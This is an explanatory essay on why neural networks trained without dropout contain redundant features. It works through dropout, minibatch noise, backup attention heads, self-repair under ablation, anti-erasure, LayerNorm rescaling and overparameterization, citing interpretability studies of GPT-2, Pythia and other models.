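# Why gradient descent produces redundant features in networks trained without dropout

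## Redundant features, gradient descent and the kinds of noise in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and passes the result, called its activation, to the next layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and represents in its activations, such as whether a picture contains a curved edge or whether a name has already occurred in a sentence.

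Trained networks often compute the same feature in several places. Researchers loosely call such features redundant, because a smaller network without the extra copies could compute the same function or a very similar one. Dropout, a common training technique, explains some of this redundancy. It switches units off at random, and a network with spare copies loses less accuracy when that happens. But redundant features also appear in networks trained without dropout, and the reason is still an open question.

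### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights and a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight changes, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

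The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Without weight decay or a similar addition, the rule does not favor small or tidy networks, and a weight moves only if moving it would change the loss on the training examples.

Computing the exact slope takes a pass through the whole training set. In practice, engineers estimate it from a small random sample, called a minibatch, and use that estimate to take a step. This is stochastic gradient descent. Suppose that four examples give slopes of 3, 1, 1 and −1 for some weight, so the exact average is 1. A minibatch of the first two gives 2, which moves the weight twice as far as it should go. A minibatch of the last two gives 0, which leaves the weight where it is. These errors largely average out over many steps, and each step takes far less computation.

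### Dropout, and the puzzle without it

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton et al., 2012) describes dropout, a procedure that omits each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) with probability 0.5 each time a training example comes up. A hidden unit therefore cannot rely on any other being present. After training, all units stay on.

Dropout favours copies because spreading a signal across more units reduces the average error. Suppose a network should output 1, and dropout removes each unit with probability 1/2 and doubles the output of those that remain. If one unit carries the whole signal, the output is either 0 or 2, and the squared error is always 1. If two units carry 0.5 each, the output is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the average squared error is 0.5. With ten units carrying 0.1 each, it is 0.1.

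Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved the general version for linear networks with one hidden layer. Training with dropout there amounts to minimizing the ordinary squared error plus a penalty,

λ × Σ (size of incoming weights)² × (size of outgoing weights)²,

where the sum runs over hidden units and λ = (1 − θ)/θ for a probability θ of keeping a unit. At θ = 0.5, λ is 1, which gives the numbers above. They also showed that at every global optimum the product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes is equal across all hidden units. Dropout spreads the work as evenly as it can.

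In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained without dropout or stochastic depth (the random skipping of whole layers). When they disabled one layer's attention, a later layer often increased its own contribution, partly compensating. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported such behaviour in the small language model GPT-2, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and according to McGrath and colleagues they suspected that dropout caused it. The newer result shows that dropout is not necessary, though it may still contribute in networks trained with it. Developers now often pretrain language models without dropout, so the case is not unusual. The effect is odd because, as McGrath and colleagues observe, it protects against a kind of damage that never occurs when the model is in use, and so appears to waste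 parameters.

### The residual stream and ablation

These language models are transformers. They read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a small conventional network that works on each position separately. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which later layers read. At the end, the model rescales the stream and converts it into logits, one score for each possible next token.

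A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off separately, such as a unit, a head or a layer. Switching it off is called ablation. The experimenter can replace the component's output with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its output on some other input. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network depend on the average value as a constant, so they used averages instead.

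The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the output with all later components held fixed, which is easy to compute because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the full change in the output when the component is removed and later components respond to its absence. The total effect is often smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect removing a component to disrupt later ones too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but whose ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2. Later changes in the network offset the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair.

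### Four different things called redundancy

The word "redundancy" covers at least four things that can occur separately, so self-repair does not prove that the network holds a copy.

Clones are units in one layer that have the same activations on every input, usually because they have the same incoming weights. If two clones both compute u and each has an outgoing weight of 0.5, together they contribute u to the next layer, as a single unit with an outgoing weight of 1 would. Ablating one clone reduces this contribution to 0.5u. The other clone's activation doesn't change, because units in the same layer don't take input from each other. The direct and total effects of the ablation are therefore equal, so there is no self-repair even though the remaining clone is a perfect copy.

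A unit is linearly redundant if a linear combination of other units' activations predicts its own. Clones always qualify, but so do some units that are not clones. If three units compute a, b and a + b, for example, no two are clones, yet the next layer could replace the third by changing its weights on the first two. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix et al., 2019) takes the largest set of units in a layer whose activations are linearly independent and counts the rest as redundant.

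A unit that is redundant in this sense is not always safe to delete. In a construction by Casper and colleagues, two clones with the same activation u feed the output with weights θ/2 + b and θ/2 − b. If θ = 1 and b = 10, the weights are 10.5 and −9.5, which sum to 1, so the output is u. Deleting the unit with the negative weight changes the output to 10.5u. A unit can also be safe to delete without being redundant, if its activation is unrelated to all others but its outgoing weight is zero. Casper and colleagues also found that the two properties did not increase together in networks trained without explicit regularization that differed only in how their initial weights were drawn. Widening one group mainly added units that were safe to remove, while widening the other mainly added units correlated with each other.

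A backup component takes over a function when the component that normally performs it is removed. Wang and colleagues found the standard example in GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A few "name mover" heads do the final copying of the name. Backup heads contribute little to this in the intact model, but they start copying the name when the name movers are removed.

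Such a head need not be linearly redundant. For example, a main head might output 1 and 0 on two texts while a backup head outputs 0 and 1. Neither set of outputs is a multiple of the other, but ablating the main head changes the backup's outputs to 1 and 1. The example is not entirely artificial, since Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model too. The label "backup" describes what a head does on a particular set of inputs, and may be a poor guide to its overall function.

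Finally, self-repair can occur even when no part of the network computes the same feature a second time. In a mechanism Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x, so the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's −0.7x response. The logit therefore falls by 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair.

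The rescaling at the end of a transformer can produce the same appearance of repair without any later component compensating. Suppose the final stream is (8, 6), the model divides it by its length, 10, and the logit is the first number of the result, 0.8. If one head contributed (5, 2), its direct effect is 5/10 = 0.5. Removing that head leaves (3, 4), which has length 5, so the logit becomes 3/5 = 0.6. The logit falls by only 0.2 because dividing by 5 instead of 10 offsets the other 0.3. These are the same figures as in the example of the head above.

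Cancellation between layers appears to be common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, they found that a layer tends to partly oppose what the layer just before it added. The cosine similarity of adjacent contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exact opposition. When they changed the strength of the earlier contribution, the correction changed too. A layer that behaves this way will oppose less when there is less to oppose, which can produce anti-erasure. The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in those architectures may be the reason, but they offer this as a guess, and the families also differ in many other ways.

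### Explicit noise and minibatch noise

A network trained without dropout may still be trained with other kinds of noise. Dropout is a form of what can be called explicit noise, which is randomness that the designer adds to training. Other forms include stochastic depth and noise added to labels or gradients. Without any of these, an ordinary training run still has minibatch noise, the error in each step that comes from computing the gradient on a sample of the data. The starting weights are also random, but they are drawn once, before training, and don't add noise to the steps.

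Minibatch noise arises because different training examples push a weight in different directions. If a network trained with squared error fits every example exactly, the slope of the loss is zero for every example and therefore for every minibatch, so this noise disappears. Dropout noise remains however well the full network fits the data. The single unit carrying a signal of 1, for example, is still off by 1 on every dropout step. Language models never predict text perfectly, so their minibatch noise persists to the end of training.

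Dropout changes the average loss that training minimizes, and it also makes each step noisier. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated these two effects by experiment in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*. They trained language models with several dropout patterns per example and averaged the results, which reduces the noise but leaves the average loss unchanged. Performance on held-out text got worse as the number of patterns rose, and it recovered when they put noise of the right size back into the updates. (They call the changed objective the "explicit" effect, which is a different use of the word from "explicit noise".) The arithmetic that favours two units over one concerns average error, so it belongs to the changed objective. Minibatch sampling introduces no comparable change, because the slope at any given point, averaged over the possible minibatches, is the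 slope of the original loss. Any effect of minibatch noise on redundancy must therefore be less direct.

Explicit noise can also make copies diverge. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) built networks containing clones and continued training them. Under plain stochastic gradient descent, the clones received the same updates and stayed identical. Adding noise to the gradients let them drift apart, and so did dropout, because one clone may be on while the other is off. Dropout encourages a network to spread a function over many units, but it also makes it harder for those units to remain exact duplicates. Counting clones could therefore suggest that dropout reduces redundancy, while ablating units could suggest that it increases redundancy.

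Researchers can also remove minibatch noise, but this takes more computing time. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports an image classifier that reached over 95% accuracy with exact gradients over the full training set. The training ran longer and used gradient clipping (a cap on step size) and added regularization. The goal was accuracy, and the result is not evidence about redundant copies of features, but it does mean that researchers can run experiments with neither kind of noise.

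### What would count as an answer to "why"

Redundant copies may reduce the finished network's error. If two heads estimate the same quantity with independent errors, the average of their estimates has half the error variance of either one. If this is why the network has both heads, deleting one should increase its error on ordinary inputs. This cannot explain exact clones, because their errors are the same.

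Alternatively, the copies may have helped during training but be useless afterwards. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility for the Hydra effect, referring to the biologist Niko Tinbergen, who distinguished several questions about why an animal behaves as it does. They suggest, explicitly as conjecture, that if gradient descent occasionally breaks a component, training would contain a "natural dropout", and networks with backups would withstand it better.

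The remaining possibility is that the copies are a by-product that nothing removed. If a duplicate leaves the loss unchanged, gradient descent has no slope to follow to remove it. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but became more cautious when they saw how much the rescaling step could account for. They do not claim that all self-repair is a by-product.

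Without explicit noise, every gradient comes from running the intact network on training data. The loss doesn't depend on how a head would respond if an experimenter removed another head, so training cannot select for that backup response directly, and it must have arisen some other way. The head may have learned the behaviour on other inputs, where it was needed; the network may have passed through damaged states while it was learning; or the response may follow from a mechanism that serves another purpose.

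### The parallel-path model

To compare proposed causes it helps to have a network small enough to work out by hand. The parallel-path model takes a single number x as input and returns

f(x) = s·x, where s = Σᵢ wᵢ₁ × wᵢ₂ × … × wᵢL.

Each of the k paths, indexed by i, multiplies the signal by L weights in turn. The target is s = 1. With inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, the loss is ½(s − 1)².

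This is the simplest case of a deep linear network, a well-studied kind of network whose layers only multiply and add. Deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, but *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) showed that they go through long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error during training, much as nonlinear networks do. The version with parallel paths comes from Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), who used matrices in place of single weights in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* and asked whether several paths would share a feature or one would carry it alone. Kim and Lee (2026) take up the same question in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*. In their analysis, when the starting weights are suitably aligned to the task, the matrix problem splits into independent problems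 with one number each, which justifies using the scalar version.

Take two paths of two weights each. One solution gives the first path the weights 1 and 1 and the second path 0 and 0:

s = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Another gives all four weights the value √0.5, about 0.707:

s = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The single path and the even split both have a loss of exactly zero, as do splits of 0.9 and 0.1 or of 1.5 and −0.5. The four weights have to satisfy only one equation, so the perfect solutions form a three-dimensional surface. Dropout at 0.5 on the paths would break the tie in loss, because the average squared error would be 1 for the single path and 0.5 for the even split.

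The slope for any weight in the model is the remaining error, s − 1, which is common to all paths, times the product of the other weights in its path. If both paths start with weights of 0.5, then s = 0.5 and every weight has a slope of −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. A step size of 0.1 moves each weight to 0.525, which raises s to about 0.55 and keeps the two paths equal. Once s reaches 1, every slope is zero and plain gradient descent stops at whatever split it has reached. The loss is the same for every split with s = 1, so something else must determine the split. Step size alone can affect it. In deep versions of the model, Shi and colleagues found that small steps tend to leave the signal in a single path, while Kim and Lee show that large enough steps spread it out again.

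The model accounts for only some kinds of redundancy. Its paths run in parallel and cannot react to one another, so it contains no backup components and no anti-erasure. Its copies also split the signal between them, so removing one of two paths that each carry 0.5 removes half the signal.

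## What ablation shows in language models trained without dropout

Evidence about backup components and anti-erasure has to come from trained language models. The best-studied case is GPT-2 small, which was trained with dropout, but later work on models trained without dropout builds on those findings.

### Backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name in the sentence ("Mary" minus "John" in the earlier example). Across 100,000 such sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. They traced most of the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Even in the intact model, several of these heads have the same function. Three name movers copy the correct name, two heads detect that a name has occurred before, and four steer the name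 movers away from the repeated name.

Each name mover was knocked out by replacing its output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. The average preserves the information that the head is outputting a name, but not which name. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, although one would expect the model to fail without them.

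They then searched for the heads that had become the main contributors and labelled eight of them backup name movers, using a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers before the knockout, so the number of true spares may be closer to four than eight. Two of the others copied both names equally, and the remaining two attended mainly to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

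The knockout also changed two negative name movers, heads that normally attend to the correct name, as the name movers do, but lower its logit. After the knockout they lowered it less, and one of them even began to raise it. The net loss was therefore only 5% both because other heads began copying the name and because the negative name movers reduced its logit less.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what the more important of the two negative heads does on ordinary text. Earlier parts of GPT-2 small tend to complete "All's fair in love and" with "love", because that word has just occurred. The negative head detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". By their measure, this copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

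In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers predict a word that has already occurred, so the negative head suppresses it. When the name movers are ablated, the negative head has less to suppress, so it suppresses less. This effect is called anti-erasure, and the negative head has not taken over any copying.

Without explicit noise, training cannot select directly for self-repair after ablation. But gradient descent can select for copy suppression because it lowers the intact model's loss, and self-repair arises as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to know why copy suppression heads form, but they suggest several possible reasons, including that the heads curb overconfident predictions or correct naive copying by earlier layers. Neither of these reasons depends on the network having been trained to withstand damage.

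On the name task, the two negative heads supplied 39% of the repair, measured by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads after the name movers were ablated. The backup heads instead take over the name movers' function. They attend less to the name while the name movers are copying it. When the name movers stop, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves.

Suppression can itself have a backup. The two negative heads are in successive layers, and when the earlier one suppresses a word, less of the prediction is left for the later one to suppress. If an experimenter ablates the earlier head, the later one suppresses more. In this case the two heads do compute much the same thing, and the later head compensates by applying its usual computation to a different input.

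### The Hydra effect

To look for the same behaviour without dropout, McGrath and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". They recorded the logit of the top-ranked token for each prompt, then ablated each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLPs one at a time.

They used resample ablation, which replaces a layer's output with its output on a different prompt. The replacement is then an output the model produces naturally, whereas an output of zero may never occur in normal use. A single replacement gives a noisy result, so they averaged the effects of replacements from 15 other prompts.

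For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. To find out why, researchers recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute much more to the correct token, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

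The total compensation for an ablation is the sum of these later changes. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating a layer with a direct effect of 1 would thus lower the logit by only about 0.3. Compensation was incomplete on average for every attention layer past the thirteenth. Very early layers have almost no direct effect on the output, but ablating them has a large total effect because later layers depend on them and nothing makes up for the loss.

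The size of a layer's direct effect on a prompt predicted the compensation most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how regular the response was from prompt to prompt, not how much of the damage the model repaired.

### Takeover and released suppression can look the same

The total compensation that McGrath and colleagues calculated combines two effects, an attention layer contributing more and MLPs subtracting less. The size of the total doesn't show how much came from each.

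Suppose an early component adds 1 to the logit of the correct token. In one network, a later suppressor subtracts 0.7 times whatever the early component adds. In another network, a later stand-in adds nothing while the early component is working, but adds 0.7 when the early component is missing. The combined contribution to the logit is then:

| | Network with a suppressor | Network with a stand-in |
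|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Early component removed | 0 | 0.7 |
| Later component removed | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, the early component has a direct effect of 1, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.3, so both show 0.7 of self-repair. After the removal, only the network with the stand-in still has any support for the correct token. In the network with the suppressor, the signal is gone, and the repair is just the part of the signal that the suppressor would have cancelled anyway. An experimenter can tell the two apart by removing only the later component, which raises the output from 0.3 to 1 if that component is a suppressor and changes nothing if it is a stand-in.

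In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the contributions of attention and MLPs to the compensation shifted with depth. Changes in later attention contributed considerably more when earlier layers were ablated. By layer 22 the MLPs predicted the response much better, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that erased less. Hardly any takeover therefore happened at layer 23, which had the most regular response and is the source of the 92% figure.

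Even an increase in a later attention layer's contribution is ambiguous, because the researchers ablated and measured whole layers. A layer contains many heads, and some may copy while others suppress. Suppose a layer's copying heads add 3 to a logit and its suppressing heads subtract 2, for a total of 1. If an ablation upstream switches off the suppression, the layer's contribution rises to 3 even though no head copies more than before. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small has this mixture, with a name mover, the main negative head and four of the eight backup heads.

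### Whether the result rules out dropout

McGrath and colleagues show that self-repair can arise without dropout. This is weaker than their claim to have disproved the guess that dropout causes self-repair, because dropout could still add to it. Comparing the amounts of repair in their study and the one on GPT-2 small cannot show whether it does, since the studies differ in the model, the task and the size of the parts removed. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without dropout and ablate the same parts in both.

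Pythia, a family of open language models, allows a rougher comparison. McDougall and colleagues report that Pythia was trained without dropout and that its models also show copy suppression, though more weakly than GPT-2. Dropout may not explain the difference, because GPT-2 also uses one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into logits at the output, while Pythia uses two. McDougall and colleagues point out that sharing the matrix biases a model toward repeating the current token, which suppression could correct. GPT-2's stronger suppression may therefore be a response to this bias.

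The opposition between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured is missing from GPT-2, which supports the opposite conclusion. Dropout is not the only difference between the models in either comparison.

### Removing single heads on ordinary text

The name task and the factual prompts are narrow, and removing a whole layer is drastic. Rushing and Nanda instead removed single attention heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using text from The Pile, Pythia's training data. They used a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for the others. Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for most measurements they kept the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest.

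Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, in models trained with and without dropout, but the amount varied greatly. For some heads in Pythia-410M, a large direct effect on a token did little to predict how much the logit would fall without the head. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda had thought that the irregularity in earlier results might come from ablating entire layers, but it persisted when they ablated single heads. Self-repair ought to be more consistent if it came from a spare that exists to replace one particular head.

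Part of the repair came from the final rescaling step, LayerNorm. In Pythia, a layer's attention heads and MLP process the same input in parallel, so the output of a last-layer head goes directly to LayerNorm. Some last-layer heads still showed self-repair, which only the rescaling can have caused.

If S is the scale by which the model divides the residual stream before the ablation, and S′ the scale afterwards, the logit of the correct token changes by

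(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Suppose a token has a logit of 10 and a head's direct effect on it is 1. If removing the head shrinks the scale so that S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 1 = −0.82. Without the rescaling it would have fallen by 1, so the rescaling has repaired 0.18. A 2% change in the scale has this much effect because it multiplies the whole logit, including the other components' contributions.

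The scale usually shrinks, because a head that pushes toward the correct token tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream. For one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% when the head's output was replaced with its average, and 100% when it was replaced with zero. The amount of repair therefore depends partly on the type of ablation. Replacing a head's output with zero can disturb the scale so much that a logit the head supported goes up.

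Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30% of self-repair in some places, but in their main measurement the 30% is a share of the head's direct effect. They computed that share for each token, limited it to between 0% and 100%, and averaged the results. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling offsets 30% of the direct effect on every token, or all of it on three tokens in ten and none on the others. Setting negative values to zero also raises the average, since a token at −30% and a token at +30% then average 15% instead of 0%. They warn that the figure is better evidence that the effect exists than of its exact size.

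### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda also measured which neurons in the final MLP responded when they ablated an earlier head. A few neurons did much of the repair. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, yet for one head, the neuron that compensated most on a given token made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In the Pythia-160M example they examined most closely, the neuron that compensated most usually lowered the correct logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, which is the anti-erasure described earlier.

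The neurons involved in the repair changed from one text to another. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens. No fixed set of neurons seems to repair this head.

The sizes of these contributions call for caution because the paper selected the most helpful neurons separately for each token, after measuring how all of them had changed. It estimates that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer shift a little, with many of the shifts cancelling each other. If three neurons shift by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.3, the top neuron appears to repair 0.3 while the layer as a whole repairs 0.1. The top neurons' contributions can even add up to more than the head's entire direct effect. There is good evidence that anti-erasure happens, but its share of the total is uncertain.

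### Gradual ablation in newer models

An ordinary ablation compares a component's normal output with one replacement, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on when the signal disappears or responds gradually as the signal weakens. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varied the signal in steps in versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged statements as true or false, and the statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted.

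In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these core neurons to various levels. A level of 1 is the normal activation for the statement, −1 is the activation for its opposite, and 0 is halfway between them, where the neuron carries no information about the verdict. At each level they measured what later units contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

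contribution = a + g × level.

Here a is the unit's contribution when the core signal is absent, and g is the slope. Of 81 later units (mostly neurons, with some other directions in the weights), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for 16. Lines fitted at levels −1, 0 and 1 predicted the contributions at −½ and ½ with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. The researchers selected units whose output weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 need not hold for the network as a whole.

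They conclude that apparent self-repair is opposition that was present all along and shrinks as the signal weakens. The straight lines are good evidence against a switch that flips when a component fails, but weaker evidence against duplicated computation. In the example with the table, the suppressor has a = 0 and g = −0.7. A stand-in that responds gradually has the same slope but a = 0.7, so it contributes 0 in the intact network and 0.7 when the signal is absent. Both count as counterweights because their slopes are negative, even though the stand-in supplies part of the answer from another source.

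Ahmad and colleagues report that some of their units opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, while others had no effect. The opposing units fit their account well, but a unit that has no effect at first and helps as the signal weakens looks more like a backup. They also tested the name task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. The backup heads that McDougall and colleagues described would also have negative slopes, so a negative slope does not show that a head is a suppressor.

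Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not contradict the earlier figure of about 30%, because they altered one or two neurons on one task and their percentage is of a different quantity.

Patrawala and colleagues looked for such opposition in published training checkpoints of OLMo 7B, an open model. They found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers 5% of the way through training. It had begun to appear by 21%, then strengthened and spread to more layers. So the opposition is learned, and does not follow from the architecture alone.

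### How much of the repair is duplicated computation

Of these cases, the name task in GPT-2 small shows takeover most clearly. If negative heads account for 39% of the response among later heads, takeover can account for at most 61%. That share is substantial, but GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, and backup heads first became known through this same task.

In the model without dropout that McGrath and colleagues studied, the 70% restored in the middle layers is an upper limit on takeover, and the true share is probably well below it. Part of the 70% comes from MLPs that erase less, and part of the increase in attention may come from heads that suppress less. Late layers leave little room for takeover. On ordinary text, rescaling and anti-erasure both contribute, but Rushing and Nanda do not attribute all of the remainder to any one mechanism. Some takeover is therefore likely without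 dropout, but its size is unknown, and much of what experimenters record as self-repair does not require duplicate components or features.

As with clones, a test for self-repair can also fail to detect copies that exist. Two of the three name movers in GPT-2 small are in the same layer, so neither one's output can change when an experimenter removes the other.

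## More units than the task needs: overparameterization and initialization

The simplest explanation for redundant features is that many networks are overparameterized. They have more parameters than they need to fit the training data, so some units could duplicate others without worsening the fit.

The weak form of this hypothesis is that spare units make copies possible and nothing in plain gradient descent removes them. The strong form is that training drives spare units towards features the network has already learned.

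Copies of a unit can persist because gradient descent doesn't move a network whose slopes are all zero. Suppose a narrow network has reached such a point, and one of its units has an outgoing weight of 1. If we replace that unit with two that have the same incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the wider network computes the same function and its slopes are also all zero, so both copies remain. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes the general version, called the embedding principle, in which every such point of a narrow network reappears in all wider ones.

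This does not explain how the copies got there. Random initial weights produce near-copies only if the units have few inputs. With two inputs, about 56 of 1,000 random weight vectors will point within 10 degrees of any given direction, but practically none will with 100 inputs. Under the weak form, some other process must therefore create the copies.

### What else spare units can do

A spare unit can end up in several states other than a copy, so surplus alone doesn't predict copying. Most of the units discussed here use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's sum is negative on every training example, its output is always zero and so are the slopes of its weights. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves this "dead" unit at its initial weights.

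A live unit can stay close to its random initial weights, or it can help fit errors in the training labels. It can also cancel most of another unit's output, as in the earlier example of two clones with outgoing weights of 10.5 and −9.5.

A needlessly wide network can even have no idle units. Casper and colleagues imagine inputs of zeros and ones where the right answer is the first digit, and the other N digits contain an odd number of ones exactly when the first digit is 1. A network can solve this with one unit that reads the first digit, or with 2ᴺ units that each detect one pattern of the other digits. For N = 3, the second solution uses eight units, none of which is a copy of another.

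### Counting spare units at different widths

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size and counted two kinds of units they call frivolous. One kind, prunable units, can be removed without much change in the network's output. To estimate how many units were prunable, the researchers ablated random sets of units and found how many they could remove before more than 20% of the network's answers changed.

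To count linearly redundant units, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. If 60 directions capture 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 units, the other 40 units count as redundant. This criterion is looser than exact linear dependence, since the discarded 5% may still matter to the output.

They then calculated the gain, the average factor by which each count rises when the width doubles. They argue that it should be 2 in an untrained network. In the trained networks it was above 2 with two exceptions: linear redundancy in Inception-v3, and prunability in ResNet56 when the training labels were random. Both networks are standard image classifiers. The Inception-v3 result is less certain because hardware limits prevented them from widening the whole network beyond its standard size. In the networks trained on ImageNet,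 a large collection of labelled photographs, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant units grew at roughly the same rate as the network.

A gain above 2 shows that the number of non-redundant units grew more slowly than the width, but not necessarily that training creates copies. Suppose a layer of 100 units has 40 redundant units and 60 non-redundant ones. If a layer of 200 also needs only 60, it has 140 redundant units and the gain is 3.5. If it needs 120, it has 80 redundant units and the gain is 2. The number of non-redundant units still grew in all the networks, so the extra width was not entirely surplus.

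Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorize, also developed redundant units with a gain above 2, so memorization evidently did not use up the spare units. Adding dropout, weight decay or altered copies of the training images changed the trends only modestly.

The initial weights affect whether extra width mainly adds prunable units or redundant ones. This effect seems to depend on the variance of those weights, since changing the shape of their distribution made little difference. In small networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest initial weights gave the most linear redundancy, but with 10 inputs, the size of the initial weights hardly mattered.

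Multiplying the batch size and learning rate by the same factor had no visible effect on the trends. This is only weak evidence about the role of minibatch noise, because the two changes have opposing effects on it. Larger batches make each gradient estimate less noisy, but larger steps amplify the noise that remains.

### Random subsets of a wide layer

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a layer a new task needs. (Rushing's co-author on self-repair is a different Nanda.) They took networks trained on ImageNet, picked random units from the last layer before the output, and trained a linear classifier on those units alone. In ResNet50, 20% of the 2,048 units came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

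The following table gives the share of units they could discard at random while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy:

| Network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Flowers (102 classes) | Pets (37 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
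| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The networks differ in more than width, so Nanda and colleagues also trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers. Redundancy decreased as the layer narrowed. With eight units, the classifier needed about 90% of them to match the full layer. This is good evidence that width matters, but the number of spare units also depends on the task. ResNet50 could lose 90% of its units for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for Flowers.

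A layer can be redundant without containing copies of the same unit. Suppose a layer represents two features, a and b, with four units that compute a + b, a − b, 2a + b and a + 2b. Each unit mixes both features, and a linear classifier can recover them from any two units. Half the layer is therefore spare, even though no unit is a copy or a multiple of another.

Two of the results suggest that ResNet50 is more like this example than like a set of clones. Above about 20% of the layer, a random subset of units did about as well as the same number of principal components, which capture the most variation possible in that many dimensions. A subset full of clones would do worse, because the clones would add nothing new. The redundancy also changed little when the researchers trained a network with a penalty on correlations between units, which ought to discourage copies, or used dropout at rates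 from 0.1 to 0.8. They suggest that redundancy may be inevitable in a sufficiently wide layer.

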